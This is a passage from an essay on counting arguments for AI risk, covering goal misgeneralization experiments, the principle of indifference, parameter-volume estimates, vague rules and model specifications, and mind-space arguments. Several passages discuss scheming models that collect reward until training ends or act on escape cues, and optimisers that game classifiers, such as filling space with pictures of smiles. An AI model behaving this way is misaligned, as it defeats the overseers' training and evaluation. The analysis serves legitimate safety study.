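Davis also doubts the general claim that developers won't get what they train for because many goals fit the training data. His example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agents still played well but pursued a different goal, generally running past the coin to the end of the level.

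Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin evenly over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to pursue it wherever it was placed.

Davis points out that we couldn't have taken this for granted, because an astronomical number of strange goals also fit the modified levels, such as "get the coin if it is somewhere it has been before, and otherwise go right". Agents learned to go for the coin instead, presumably because the strange goals are more complicated.

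The correction isn't always so easy. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. They kept using location as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large region around the corner. In another maze the reward was a yellow line, and at test time the agent had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. "Yellow thing" and "line" are about equally short in English, so we would have had trouble predicting the result from description length, and a count of the possible goals wouldn't have helped either.

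Byrnes replies that the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme. Moving the coin works because an agent that wants to go right then loses reward. But a schemer that wants to go right and knows it is in training will collect the coin wherever it is. More varied levels can therefore distinguish an agent that wants the coin from one that simply goes right, but not from a schemer that has some other goal and collects coins until training is over. Byrnes accepts that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if we have other grounds for ruling out that kind of scheming. Davis had called the parody important and underappreciated, but lowered his rating of the essay from +9 to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

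The example therefore supports optimism about mistaken goals that reduce a model's reward when developers vary the training. For a model that could scheme, it is evidence only about the period before the model understands its situation.

### Bertrand's chord

Turning a count into a probability requires treating something as equally likely, whether functions, programs or goals. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, which Joseph Bertrand showed in the nineteenth century can go badly wrong. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and asked how likely a random chord of the circle is to be longer than the triangle's sides.

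- Choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end of the chord. The chord is longer than a side if its other end is on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Choose a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
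- Choose the chord's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint is inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each of the three methods is uniform over a different quantity, and the question doesn't specify which to use. A May 2026 LessWrong post argued that the description "a random goal" is just as incomplete until someone specifies how the goal is drawn.

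One commenter objected that this only moves the problem up a level, because there are many ways to spread probability over possible minds and hardly any give much to minds that value human happiness. The post's author replied that the objection was a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness. Another commenter asked whether we should then assign a 50% probability to a superintelligence spending its time building anime cat-girls. The author said no, because total ignorance doesn't justify even odds either.

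A better objection was that we can specify a method for AI by considering every possible setting of a gigantic network's weights at a fixed precision. Some tiny share of these settings would be superintelligent, and the commenter expected only a tiny share of those to be friendly. The author accepted this as a more reasonable place to start, but compared it to considering every possible genome. Hardly any of the genomes that produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Mice have legs anyway, because evolution doesn't draw genomes at random. The author conceded that counting arguments provide some evidence, but said they provide less the further they are from how training works.

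Belrose and Pope go further and reject the principle of indifference altogether. They say it works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. If we apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, it implies that dice should often end up balanced on a corner. They also discuss a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer to apply the principle only to whatever explains everything else. That could save the counting argument if an AI had a goal slot, a separate part that held its goal, and the rest of the system would serve any goal placed there. We could then spread probability evenly over the goals the slot could hold and derive the AI's behaviour from them.

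They doubt that training produces such a slot, because keeping a system ready to serve any goal takes a lot of resources, and networks trained for one task usually do better than networks assembled from separate reusable parts. An internal objective also needn't describe what the whole system pursues. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans with a language model and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it considers enough plans, it may choose one in which staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. It won't hack the classifier, because nothing about hacking resembles the features that marked safe plans in the classifier's training data.

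On their view, a goal is only a convenient summary of behaviour, so trainers just have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This weakens arguments that depend on a goal slot, including Hubinger's division of a model into three parts, but it doesn't settle whether a model will scheme. A schemer and an honest model behave differently when they have a real chance to take power, and we can ask, without mentioning goals, which behaviour training will produce. The hospital planner is also an easy case, because its classifier knows nothing about what would follow from a plan, and people worry about scheming in models that do know.

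### Measuring the weights

Developers choose the distribution from which they draw a neural network's initial parameters, so we don't need the principle of indifference to assign initial probabilities. The probability of a function before training is the share of parameter settings that produce it, weighted by that distribution.

We can calculate this exactly for the threshold unit with two inputs. If we draw its two weights and its threshold independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit is always on with probability 27.7 per cent and always off with the same probability. It computes "both inputs are on" 1.5 per cent of the time, and it never computes XOR. If all 16 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of 6.25 per cent. The two constant functions together get more than half of the probability, although we did not build in a preference for simple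 functions.

Larger networks have a similar bias. Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave untrained networks random parameters and found that they favoured simple Boolean functions, as *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) recounts. This bias must be strong to explain learning. Around 2^k functions can have a description of k bits, so if the probability of each one fell more slowly than 2^−k, complicated functions would still be more likely as a group than simple ones. Mingard and colleagues argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) that the bias is strong enough to offset the growing number of functions at higher complexity. This response to the addition parody relies on evidence about networks rather than an analogy with programs.

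Training might still select in some other way. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) discusses the volume hypothesis, which says that training mostly finds the good solutions that take up the most volume in parameter space. It cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until a network fit the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalised about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which the chance of each result depends only on its initial probability and its fit to the data, is probably false for real networks. They find the hypothesis more plausible as a rule about which region of parameter space training ends up in.

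Scherlis and Belrose also estimate the volume around a particular trained network. From the network's parameters, they move in a random direction until its predictions have changed by more than a set amount, and record the distance. The volume depends on this distance raised to the power of the number of parameters, so for a network with 31 million parameters, a direction in which the distance is 1 per cent longer counts for about 10^134,000 times as much. A few random directions will almost certainly miss the ones that contribute most of the volume, so the simple estimate is millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by using information from training to look in flatter directions.

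For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing a network this similar at random is one in 10^360,000,000. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 per parameter. The experiments on memorisation found only about 1 to 4 bits of stored data per parameter. The two methods measure different things, but some of the gap may arise because the volume estimate is often only a lower bound. The comparisons between networks are more informative. Volume shrank as a language model trained, and overfitted networks had smaller volumes than those that generalised well, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

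*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, 2025) connects this kind of volume to description length through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Its main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ. As c approaches zero, the volume of parameter settings with at most c extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ.

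Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If its error is a² + b², the settings with an error of at most c form a disc with an area of πc, so λ is 1. If its error is a², b can be anything, and the settings form a strip with an area of 4√c, so λ is 1/2. If c is one millionth, picking out the disc takes about 20 bits and picking out the strip takes about 10, although both networks have two parameters. Urdshals proves that some two-part code, which describes first the model and then the data, has an excess length that involves λ. This result gives a precise reason why a network with many parameters can have a short description.

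None of this work has measured goals. The Boolean experiments measure functions with a few inputs, and the volume estimates measure how similar a network's predictions are on a set of test inputs. A schemer and an honest model can make the same predictions on all those inputs, so a region that Scherlis and Belrose treat as one behaviour could in principle contain both.

Belrose and Pope do try to apply what researchers know about networks to scheming. They say that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when a subtle cue suggests that it could escape. This is only a weak reason to think e is large, because any useful assistant also has to respond very differently to "delete the files" and "don't delete the files".

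Researchers could train one network to scheme and another to be honest, then compare their volumes. But if the volumes differ by something like Carlsmith's 50 bits, the difference for a model the size of Pythia 31M would be about one part in 24 million of the estimated total, and the estimate is far less accurate than that.

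## When a short phrase does not fix one concept

Everyday English lacks the fixed decoder that the counting theorem requires, partly because many English phrases are vague. There are finitely many short phrases, but that doesn't mean they express only finitely many concepts. A vague phrase, such as "be honest" or "avoid harm", leaves some cases open, and settling those cases differently gives different concepts.

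### Counting the ways to settle borderline cases

Suppose a sign bans vehicles from a park. Lorries are clearly vehicles and sandwiches clearly aren't, but skateboards, prams and toy cars could go either way. A precisification is one way of settling every borderline case. If we can count each case as a vehicle or not, independently of the others, then k borderline cases allow 2^k exact concepts. Ten cases allow 1,024, and thirty allow over a billion.

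Borderline cases aren't always independent. Anyone taller than a tall person is also tall, so a precisification of "tall" only has to fix where the tall heights begin. Twenty borderline heights therefore allow 21 precisifications, rather than the 2^20 = 1,048,576 that independent cases would allow. But if the boundary can be any real number between 178 and 185 centimetres, a single word allows infinitely many exact concepts. Measuring to the nearest millimetre leaves 71 possible boundaries, and specifying one takes about six bits.

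The objection is right that finitely many phrases can correspond to infinitely many concepts, but this does little to help with the scarcity of short descriptions when the number of cases is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are about 10^95 phrases of under twenty words, so picking one takes about 316 bits. If no phrase has more than k borderline cases, the phrases together allow at most about 2^(316 + k) concepts. Even if every phrase left open half of the 2^40 cases over forty yes-or-no attributes, they would allow fewer than one in 2^549,000,000,000 of the possible concepts. To allow most concepts, some phrases would have to leave open all but a few hundred of the trillion cases, which would make them nearly meaningless.

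The objection is stronger against claims about the length of one particular goal. "Do no harm" takes 80 bits at 8 bits per character. If the phrase has 1,000 independent borderline cases, it supplies only 80 of the about 1,080 bits needed to pick out one exact goal.

### What vagueness does to the count

Philosophers disagree about whether those other 1,000 bits are missing. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that "vehicle" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On this view, the phrase already picks out one concept, even though whoever wrote the sign didn't know exactly which one, and the counting theorem applies unchanged.

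Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, hold that no single boundary is the right one. They count a statement about vehicles as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary. The phrase then decodes to a set of up to 2^k concepts, and specifying one of them takes up to k more bits.

Others hold that being a vehicle comes in degrees, so a skateboard might be a vehicle to degree 0.4. A phrase can then describe a single grading of all the cases. But with eleven possible grades, there are 11^N gradings of N cases, compared with 2^N concepts. A typical grading takes about 3.5 bits per case to specify instead of one, so an even smaller fraction of gradings have short descriptions. Turning a grading into a yes-or-no rule also requires a cut-off.

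Unless epistemicism is right, "borderline" is probably vague too, so k may have no exact value. Any argument that uses 2^k therefore relies on an estimate.

### Including the interpreter

One reply is that a phrase does determine exactly one concept once we fix who or what applies it. For example, we could ask a language model with fixed weights, fixed instructions and no randomness in its answers whether the phrase applies to each possible object in the park. It must answer yes or no each time, so its answers would settle every borderline case.

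The interpreter then belongs in the description. If p is the phrase, w the interpreter and c the resulting concept, then up to a small correction

K(c) ≤ K(p) + K(w).

"No vehicles" takes 88 bits, but a model used to interpret it can take up to 128 billion bits if it has 8 billion 16-bit parameters. We can leave the model out by measuring the conditional complexity K(c | w), but the short length then applies only to that model. This is reasonable for comparing two goals that the same model will apply, but misleading if someone else's model will apply the phrase, because the same 88 bits may give a different concept.

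A fixed panel of five models can give a phrase at most five exact meanings, however many cases they disagree about, and picking one of the five takes only 2.3 bits. The figure of 2^k is therefore an upper limit on the ambiguity, and the actual amount is an empirical question.

### Models that apply written rules

AI developers publish model specifications, which set out in English how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that these specifications don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that brought the two values in a pair into conflict, along with versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph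 with no caveats, promising the board that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed the twelve responses on it. Of about 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

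These totals are weak evidence about any single document, because the companies trained their models differently and the scenarios were meant to be difficult. In a narrower test by Zhang and colleagues, three models judged whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own specification. A majority of the judges faulted all five in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where the answers differed least, and in 9.7 per cent of those where they differed most. Some of these failures came from conflicts between principles, such as assuming that users have good intentions and preventing harm. Making each principle exact wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict.

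The judges' disagreements are better evidence of vagueness, since all three had the same document and the same responses. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 per cent of responses. Overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a model gave a parent the homeschool science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the principles, not to oversights.

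Single rules cause the same trouble. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five openly available models apply them to 1,000 real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was over 85 per cent. (It is hard to know what a recipe for soup would have to include to comply.)

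Courts deal with ambiguous laws partly through canons, which are principles for reading a text. He and colleagues wrote twelve instructions based on canons, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tested them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Giving every judge the same instruction usually reduced disagreement, though for some rules only a few of the twelve helped. Once the list is fixed, choosing an instruction takes only 3.6 bits, but the judges also have to follow it in the same way.

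Rewording the rules worked better. He and colleagues had one model judge each conversation under all twelve instructions and measured how evenly its verdicts split. The rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" scored 0.413 bits on average, about what an 11-to-1 split in every conversation would give. After a refiner model changed the rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the score fell to 0.033.

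Rewording a rule can increase agreement by changing what the rule requires. A rule that every response satisfies, for example, would produce perfect agreement. One original rule required each response to "discourage and oppose" torture, while its replacement required only that a response not "promote or condone" it. If the rules are read literally, an answer about gardening breaks the first and satisfies the second. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions found no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

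### Short labels for a network's features

Researchers who study a network's internals also rely on short English phrases. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then writes a short description of each feature based on passages that strongly activate it. Another model tests the description by using it to predict when the feature will be active in other text.

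van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how reliable these scores are. They used two models, one of which was Pythia-160M, a small language model. On four collections of text, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity in Pythia-160M was between 0.567 and 0.705. When the scorer had to tell passages that activated a feature from random ones, its average score was between 0.655 and 0.688, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The descriptions clearly contain some information, but they leave a lot of the activity unpredicted.

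Scores for individual features were much less stable than the averages. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a different random sample from the same text, on most measures the ten best-described features overlapped with the previous ten about as much as expected by chance. For the correlation measure in Pythia-160M, the choice of sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in scores. A high score for one label on one sample is therefore weak evidence that the label describes its feature well.

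Even an accurate label may fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. By the counting theorem, k labels can supply at most log2 k bits, so 235 labels can supply at most 7.9 of the 9.5 bits needed to identify one of the 722 features. Because the experts used some labels far more than others, the labels actually supplied 6.65 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

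However, these features came from two models and many layers. Someone who knows which layer a feature is in needs fewer bits from the label, so McCann's figure probably overstates the ambiguity for that person. Labels can also collide without being vague, because "plural nouns" could have an exact meaning and still be true of all 101 features. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a description as a hypothesis to test, including on passages that resemble the right ones but shouldn't activate the feature.

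*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a newer method in which one copy of a language model turns its internal activity at some point into a written description, and another copy acts as the interpreter, turning the description back into activity. If the result matches the original, the words contain enough information for the second copy, but they may not contain enough for a person, who can't run the same decoder. The complete description therefore includes both the words and the second copy, which is itself an adapted language model.

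### Ordinary cases and chosen cases

Another reply to the objection is that exact boundaries rarely matter. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky imagines each object as a point in a space with a dimension for every characteristic, such as mass, volume and shape. Robins form a tight cluster near sparrows and pigeons, while penguins and ostriches are further out. A definition such as "feathered flying things" only has to lead the listener to the cluster of birds. Penguins don't fly, but Yudkowsky says that objecting to the definition may just be "nitpicking" if it works well enough in practice.

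This is convincing for someone who meets birds in the usual way. If one case in a million is borderline, two precise versions of the concept differ on at most one case in a million, and an ordinary user may never come across such a case.

An optimiser that examines 10 million options can expect to find about ten borderline ones, and the chance that it finds none is about one in 22,000. Whether it chooses one depends on how well they score. Rules often forbid high-scoring options, so the best remaining option may be close to the boundary. For instance, a firm that wants to sell as much as possible without "misleading" anyone has a reason to look for advertisements that are only arguably misleading.

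Yudkowsky made a similar point later in 2008, in reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more powerful machines as what they value. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful machine might fill space with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard objected that a machine that capable would not be fooled by them.

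But a machine that could tell the pictures from happy people might still pursue whatever its classifier scores highly. Greater intelligence also doesn't settle every borderline case, since people who understand each other still dispute whether pleasure from a drug counts as real happiness. Clusters of existing things are little help here, because an optimiser can make things unlike any of the examples.

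A cautious designer could permit only the options allowed under every reasonable precise reading of the phrase. In the park, this would keep out skateboards and prams along with lorries. The approach excludes some good options, and it protects only against ambiguities captured by the readings someone has considered. It would still permit the microscopic smiles if they counted as "happy" under every one of those readings.

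### Lewis's natural candidates

A thing can also belong to more than one cluster. *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* gives the example of dolphins, which share some features with other water-dwelling animals and some with other mammals. So even if a word stands for a natural cluster, we may have to decide which one.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that the way we use words is compatible with much stranger interpretations. Suppose we reinterpret "Billy" as a name for the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" as a name for Billy. Suppose we also reinterpret "is a person" so that it applies to the Taj Mahal and to every person except Billy. "Billy is a person" is still true. If we adjust every other predicate in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so we can't rule out the new interpretation by checking which sentences are true.

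David Lewis proposed that some candidates are better than others because they are more natural. The perfectly natural properties are the basic ones that a finished physics would describe, perhaps including charge and mass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, Lewis counted one property as more natural than another if its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones is shorter and less complex. In an example from *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, if positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, defining the property of having both takes just one "and". On the usual reading of Lewis, a word means the most natural candidate that roughly fits its use. Weatherson notes in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning* that Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this reading.

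Under this proposal, meaning depends on description length in a language whose basic vocabulary comes from physics, so giving "grue" a short name does not make it more natural. Putnam's interpretation also seems less natural, since the obvious way to define its version of "person" is to add the swap to the ordinary definition, which makes it longer. But we still have to choose which methods of building complex predicates to allow, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, the naturalness ranking may depend significantly on that choice.

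Naturalness also doesn't remove ordinary vagueness. A definition of "tall" with a cutoff at 180.3 centimetres is about as short as one with a cutoff at 180.4, and both fit how people use the word. Lewis's proposal works much better for ruling out bizarre candidates than for choosing between similar ones.

### An interpretation made of numbers

Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that a bizarre interpretation can count as the correct one under Lewis's theory. He considers a version in which an interpretation has to make true all the platitudes that people find too obvious to question. He then uses Leon Henkin's theorem that any consistent theory in standard first-order logic has a model, meaning a set of objects and an interpretation of the words that together make the theory true. The objects can be anything, as long as there are the right number of them.

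Suppose the whole theory is "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog". We can take the numbers 0 and 1 as the objects and let "dog" apply only to 0. Both sentences are then true, although this interpretation has nothing to do with dogs.

Williams applies this to everything people take for granted. He supposes that their platitudes are consistent with there being only some finite number n of things. Henkin's theorem then supplies an interpretation in which those things are the numbers from 0 to n − 1. We can define each predicate by listing the numbers it applies to, so we can write the whole interpretation with a finite number m of logical connectives. The number m is enormous, but it doesn't depend on what matter is made of.

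The length of the intended interpretation depends on how many layers of physics there are, because "human" has to be defined in terms of fundamental physics, through cells, molecules, atoms and quarks. A world could be exactly like ours down to the quarks, except that its quarks consist of smaller particles, which may consist of smaller ones still. The people there accept the same platitudes, so the list of numbers still works and m stays the same, but each new layer makes the definition of "human" longer. If m is a million, and the intended interpretation takes 100,000 connectives and doubles with each layer, four more layers bring it to 1.6 million. The numerical interpretation is then shorter, so by Lewis's standard the intended one is wrong, and people's names for one another could refer to numbers.

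Putnam's swap added length to the ordinary interpretation, but the list of numbers isn't built from that interpretation. The argument is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's objection to inferring preferences from behaviour, because in both cases the simplest account that fits the evidence may not be the intended one. Williams adds that we have no grounds for confidence that our world has few enough layers for the intended interpretation to be the simplest.

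One response is to deny that people's platitudes are consistent with there being only finitely many things. Williams replies that a more cautious community could remain undecided about whether there are finitely many things, and its words still shouldn't refer to numbers. Another response is to use evidence other than platitudes, such as people's conventions of uttering a sentence only when they believe a certain thing. Lewis developed a theory of this kind, and Williams leaves open whether it escapes the problem.

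A more direct response is to count some everyday properties as perfectly natural. If being human is one of them, extra layers of particles no longer lengthen its definition. Williams considers it a serious drawback that this adds fundamental properties to our account of the world to solve a problem about language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Theodore Sider suggests instead that relative naturalness depends on other factors as well as length. Williams would also accept another objective way to separate interesting large-scale properties from arbitrary ones, if it didn't rely on what people mean or think. Williams doesn't offer one.

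## When the list of descriptions is finite but too long to search

Suppose we have dealt with vagueness, so that every phrase in our language picks out exactly one concept. Only finitely many concepts then have a ten-word description. We could in principle find the one we want by working through the list, but the list is too long to search in practice.

With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 30,000^10 strings of ten words, or about 6 × 10^44, so specifying one takes about 149 bits. A computer that checked 10^18 strings a second would need about 6 × 10^26 seconds to check them all, or 19 billion billion years, which is more than a billion times the age of the universe. Adding an eleventh word would multiply the time by 30,000.

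### Shortening the list

Most of these strings are gibberish. If grammar and sense left an average of 1,000 possible words at each position, there would be 10^30 sensible strings, and the same computer would need about 32,000 years to go through them. With 100 possible words at each position, it would need 100 seconds. The computer saves this time only if it can build sensible strings word by word, instead of generating every string and rejecting the bad ones.

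Removing synonyms saves much less. If every word had one exact synonym, each meaning would appear 2^10 = 1,024 times, and removing the duplicates would take only 10 bits off the 149. We would also have to recognise when two descriptions mean the same thing.

No general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function. Suppose we had a checker that could do this for any pair. Take any program P that needs no input. We write one program that ignores its input, runs P and prints 0 if P stops, and another that prints 0 immediately. The two compute the same function exactly when P stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case, which is also why no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

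We can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent, and in a restricted language we may be able to check every pair. Two descriptions in the tennis format are equivalent if they accept the same days, and there are only 24 days to try. Even for unrestricted programs, the correct answers for all pairs below a fixed length form a finite table, so some program prints that table, but it is hard to know which one.

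### The fifth busy beaver

For one small class of programs, people have completed a table of this kind, though it covers only whether each program halts. The programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. At each step, a machine follows the rule for its current state and the symbol it is reading. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If there is no such rule, the machine halts.

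The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when started on a tape of all 0s. Tibor Radó introduced the problem in 1962 as a simple source of functions that no program can compute. If we know S(n), we can run any of these machines on the same tape for S(n) steps, and a machine that hasn't halted by then never will.

A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, each with 21 options (two symbols, two directions and five states, or no rule). That makes 21^10 (about 16.7 trillion) possible tables, so 44 bits are enough to specify one. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870.

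Our imaginary computer, at 10^18 steps a second, could run all 16.7 trillion machines for that long in about 13 minutes. But we would then know only which machines had halted. The main difficulty was determining whether any of the others would halt later, not the length of the list.

Blanchard and colleagues shortened the list. They started with an empty table of rules, ran the machine until it needed a missing rule, and made a copy of the table for each way of filling that rule in. If the first rule makes a machine write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine moves right forever and never uses its other nine rules, so one short argument covers all 794 billion machines with that first rule. When machines differed only in the names of their states or were mirror images of each other, they kept just one. This left 181,385,789 machines, about one in 92,000 of the original list.

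Nearly 97 per cent of these machines either halted soon or fell into a repeating pattern. For most of the rest, the proof used a set of configurations. A configuration is the machine's state, its position on the tape and the tape's contents. If the set contains the starting configuration, no step leads out of the set and no configuration in it halts, then the machine runs forever, which can be proved this way without simulating every step.

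The automatic methods couldn't decide thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these enters its final loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. In total, 48,379,894 machines halt and 133,005,895 don't. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the winning machine in 1989, and it took another 35 years to prove that no other machine beats it.

With six states, the same shortening leaves about 33 billion machines, only 180 times as many as with five. About 1,214 of them were still unsettled when Blanchard and colleagues published their paper in 2025, a year after the proof for five states was complete. One of these, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down. It halts only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers were as random as coin flips, the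 chance of this would now be less than one in 10^224,000,000. Nobody has proved that it never halts, though, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for decades. Another six-state machine does halt, but only after more steps than the value of a tower of 65,536 twos, each the exponent of the one below.

One Turing machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and one with 748 states halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, is inconsistent. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove that the 748-state machine runs forever, so it can't prove the value of S(748). That machine's table takes about 17,000 bits, less than the page of Python in the argument about human values. A finite list of one-page descriptions can therefore contain entries whose halting can't be settled from the usual axioms of mathematics.

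### A trillion bits of minds

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, uses the size of a finite list in the opposite way, to discourage claims about everything on it. He calls "What will AIs do?" a trick question because "AI" covers nearly every possible mind, and human minds are a tiny dot among them. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a claim that all minds do something has 2^(10^12) chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. He advises against saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

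This is good advice because people often make the mistake of imagining themselves in the machine's place and assuming that every mind would act as they would. The claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be kind covers an enormous number of designs, so it needs a reason that applies to all of them.

But having many chances to fail doesn't make a universal claim false. For example, x² − x is even for every whole number x of a trillion bits or fewer. This claim has about 2^(10^12) chances to fail, but it is true because x² − x is x(x − 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even. The claim that x² − x is odd for some x on this list has just as many chances to be true, and it's false. Some universal claims about minds are also true. If every mind on the list is a program, then by Turing's theorem none of them can correctly judge, for every program, whether it stops.

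To get a probability from the number of cases, we would have to assume something about how the cases are related. Suppose each of N minds had an independent probability p of breaking some rule. The probability that none broke it would be (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN). With N at 2^(10^12), this is practically zero even if p is as small as 2^−(10^11). But the cases aren't independent if one fact about minds makes all of them follow the rule, just as one fact about neighbouring numbers settles the question for every x. We would then have to estimate how likely it is that such a fact exists, which we can't do from N.

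Yudkowsky later made the same argument with a million bits instead of a trillion, on a LessWrong page about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. The change made N smaller by a factor of about 2^(10^12) but didn't affect the argument. He conceded on that page that the argument is extremely generic and would work for any property of a mind, but he still gave it weight.

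N is also the number of descriptions, not the number of minds. Most strings of a trillion bits presumably don't describe a mind, and commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay asked what counts as one. Even if a mind with some property is on the list, we can't infer from that how likely anybody is to build it. The essay doesn't give a probability, and treating every description as equally likely would just apply the principle of indifference again.

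### Search that follows structure

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges argues that the case for inevitable AI catastrophe treats AI development as something like a random draw from this space, and compares it to a creationist argument against evolution. The creationist counts the possible sequences of a protein, estimates that hardly any of them work, and concludes that evolution could never have found one. In some versions, the estimated chance is one in 10^77 or one in 10^150.

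Natural selection keeps helpful mutations and builds on them, but such a calculation assumes that the whole protein has to appear at once. Gyges likens the creationist to someone who says nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Working proteins also tend to resemble other working proteins. For example, the ones that detect red and green light in the eye are about 96 per cent similar, so getting from one to the other takes far fewer changes than starting from nothing.

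The ten-word strings show how much difference this can make. Suppose we have to guess a string that somebody has written down. If they tell us only whether the whole string is right, we may need 6 × 10^44 guesses. If they mark each word separately, we can guess the first word in the dictionary repeated ten times, then the second word repeated ten times, and so on, and we will have the whole string within 30,000 guesses. The list is as long as before, but each answer now rules out many strings at once.

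Gyges finds the same mistake in how people read the No Free Lunch theorems, under which any two optimisation methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. Optimisation works in practice because the problems people care about aren't a random sample of all possible problems. The unbiased learner in the tennis example had no such restriction. The theorems no longer hold under the length-weighted prior, which favours problems with short descriptions.

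AI developers don't draw minds at random either. They start from human data and earlier systems, make fairly small changes, and can study each result before going on. A huge untrained network with random parameters does nothing useful, so no one can reach more than a tiny part of the space of minds. On this view, we should ask which minds developers can reach and whether they know enough to choose among them.

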